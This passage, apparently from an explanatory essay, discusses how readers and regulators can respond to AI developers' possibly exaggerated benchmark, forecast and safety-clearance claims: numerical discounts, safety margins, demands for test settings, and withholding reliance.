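Developers may also exaggerate more to offset the discount. Suppose a model's true score is 70, its developer claims 75, and readers learn to subtract 5. A developer that wants readers to believe 75 will now claim 80. Once readers learn to subtract 10, a competitor that honestly reports 70 will appear to have scored 60, so it has to exaggerate for readers to arrive at its true score. Similarly, advisers in the coin-jar experiment raised their figures by more than participants discounted them. Basing each developer's discount on its own record would protect honest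 developers but leave fewer pairs for each estimate.

Discounting an estimate too much also throws away what insiders know. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts contained information missing from a large set of accounting and economic data, and AI developers probably have a bigger advantage over outsiders than analysts do. Suspicion can even lead to a correction in the wrong direction, as it did in the Cybench forecasts.

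### Discount, margin, data or refusal

Besides subtracting a number, a reader can leave a safety margin, ask for more data or decline to rely on the claim.

| Claim | Response | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Test score with known settings and comparable pairs | Numerical discount | The developer changes how it tests |
| Test score without settings | Demand for data | Someone repeats the test under stated conditions |
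| Forecast of future capability | Demand for a date and an exact test | The date arrives |
| Research speed-up or a result near a threshold | Wider range and a safety margin | Better measurement narrows the range |
| Safety clearance from an untested checker | Withhold reliance | Someone measures how many unsafe models it passes |

A reader can set a safety margin without knowing which way the developer's estimate is biased, because the margin depends on which mistake would do more harm. Banking regulators use one when they require a bank to hold capital equal to a multiple of its estimated loss. For the research speed-up, suppose a regulator wants no more than a 5% chance that a developer has passed a factor of 2 without extra safeguards. If the claim's standard deviation is 0.15, the safeguards should start at a claimed factor of 1.75. If possible bias raises the standard deviation to 0.34,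 they should start at about 1.45. Some developers would then have to add safeguards before they needed them, and a developer that expected the margin might lower its estimate to offset it.

Asking for data is the best response when the missing facts exist and are easy to share. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that developers should explain what changed in a test whenever they revise a score. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* goes further, proposing that outside organisations run all the tests whose scores developers report when they release a model. That would produce the missing pairs or make them unnecessary. A developer has good reason to keep its training methods secret but much less reason to hide the settings of a public test, so refusing to share the settings should make readers more suspicious.

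Withholding reliance on a claim means returning to the estimate the reader had before it, not assuming the claim is false. In the clearance example, that leaves a 10% chance that the model is unsafe. Whether a pass should change a decision depends on the stakes. If using an unsafe model would do 50 times as much harm as using a safe one would do good, a model is worth using only when the chance that it is unsafe is below about 2%. A pass from the honest checker lowers the chance enough, but a pass from the lenient or unknown checker doesn't.

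The reader can also reduce the stakes, for instance by giving the model less access to important systems. If the harm from an unsafe model would then be only ten times the benefit of a safe one, the acceptable chance that the model is unsafe rises to about 9%. A pass from even the lenient checker would then be enough, although the model would still be too risky without a pass.
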